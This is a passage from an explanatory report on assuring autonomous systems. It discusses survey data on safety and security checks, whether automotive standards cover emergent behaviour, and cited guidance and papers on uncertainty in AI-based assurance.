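Of 36 respondents, 56 percent had checked safety but only four (11 percent) had checked security, so at most four of these projects could have combined evidence about both in a joint safety and security case. On another question, only 56 percent of respondents said they had specifically verified or validated the autonomous functions.

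The survey data are from 2019, before several standards for autonomous systems existed. Only 12 percent of the autonomous components used machine learning, and rules written by programmers were the most common approach. The survey also included some engineers who used model-based methods but were not building an autonomous system. Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues are repeating the survey, and the present figures may be quite different.

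### Are the standards enough if engineers apply them together?

There is a good argument that the existing standards and rules are sufficient. Between them, the car standards cover faults, inadequate functions and attacks, which leaves few causes of harm outside their scope. They require specialists to communicate, and the UN rules now also require an argument about the whole system. An engineer who followed all of them thoroughly would have several opportunities to notice that a security measure could trigger a dangerous stop.

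The opposing view is that each standard covers one cause, while emergent behaviour can have several causes at once and is not the responsibility of any single specialist. The *Technical Guide* (2025) from BSI, Britain's national standards body, reports that safety and security engineers have developed largely incompatible models because each field simplified the world differently. As a result, each may overlook a danger or assume that the other is dealing with it. The guide lists "System has no emergent properties" among common but mistaken assumptions. It explains that engineers often build systems from components whose interfaces they only partly know, so unused or undocumented functions can cause surprises.

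SCSC's *Guidance on the Through-Life Assurance of Engineered Complex Systems (v2.0)* (2026) says that traditional tools cannot adequately analyse complex systems, partly because of emergent behaviour. This claim is too broad for the drone's failures, because comparing two numbers would have exposed its outdated sensor delay and a careful review could have exposed the clock problem. It is more accurate for systems whose surroundings or learned components nobody can describe fully.

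Burton and McDermid (2023) argue in *Closing the gaps* that more automation, the use of AI and open surroundings lead to emergent complexity, which makes the assurance process itself uncertain. They consider this particularly true of the risks that ISO 21448 covers, which arise when nothing has failed. In the drone's assurance case, this uncertainty would mainly affect the list of interactions and the match between the models and the real drone. A certificate of compliance does not remove the uncertainty, because the company can follow every required step and still not know about a new crane or a misleading camera image.

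The second view is therefore more convincing, although another standard for emergent behaviour would not necessarily help. Such a standard could require a search for dangerous interactions, but it could not list the interactions in a drone its writers had never seen. It would be more useful to make one named person responsible for the claim that the parts do not interact dangerously, and to give that person the authority to question both teams and delay the release. BSI similarly advises the organisations responsible for a system to take responsibility for how the whole system operates and to discuss risks with their suppliers.

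In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, a paper for a 2026 safety symposium, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) examine how far current methods fall short of the confidence that engineers expect in conventional safety-critical systems. They trace the gaps to the causes of uncertainty in assurance arguments and propose extending conventional methods within one overall framework. They expect the combined extensions to only partly close the gaps.
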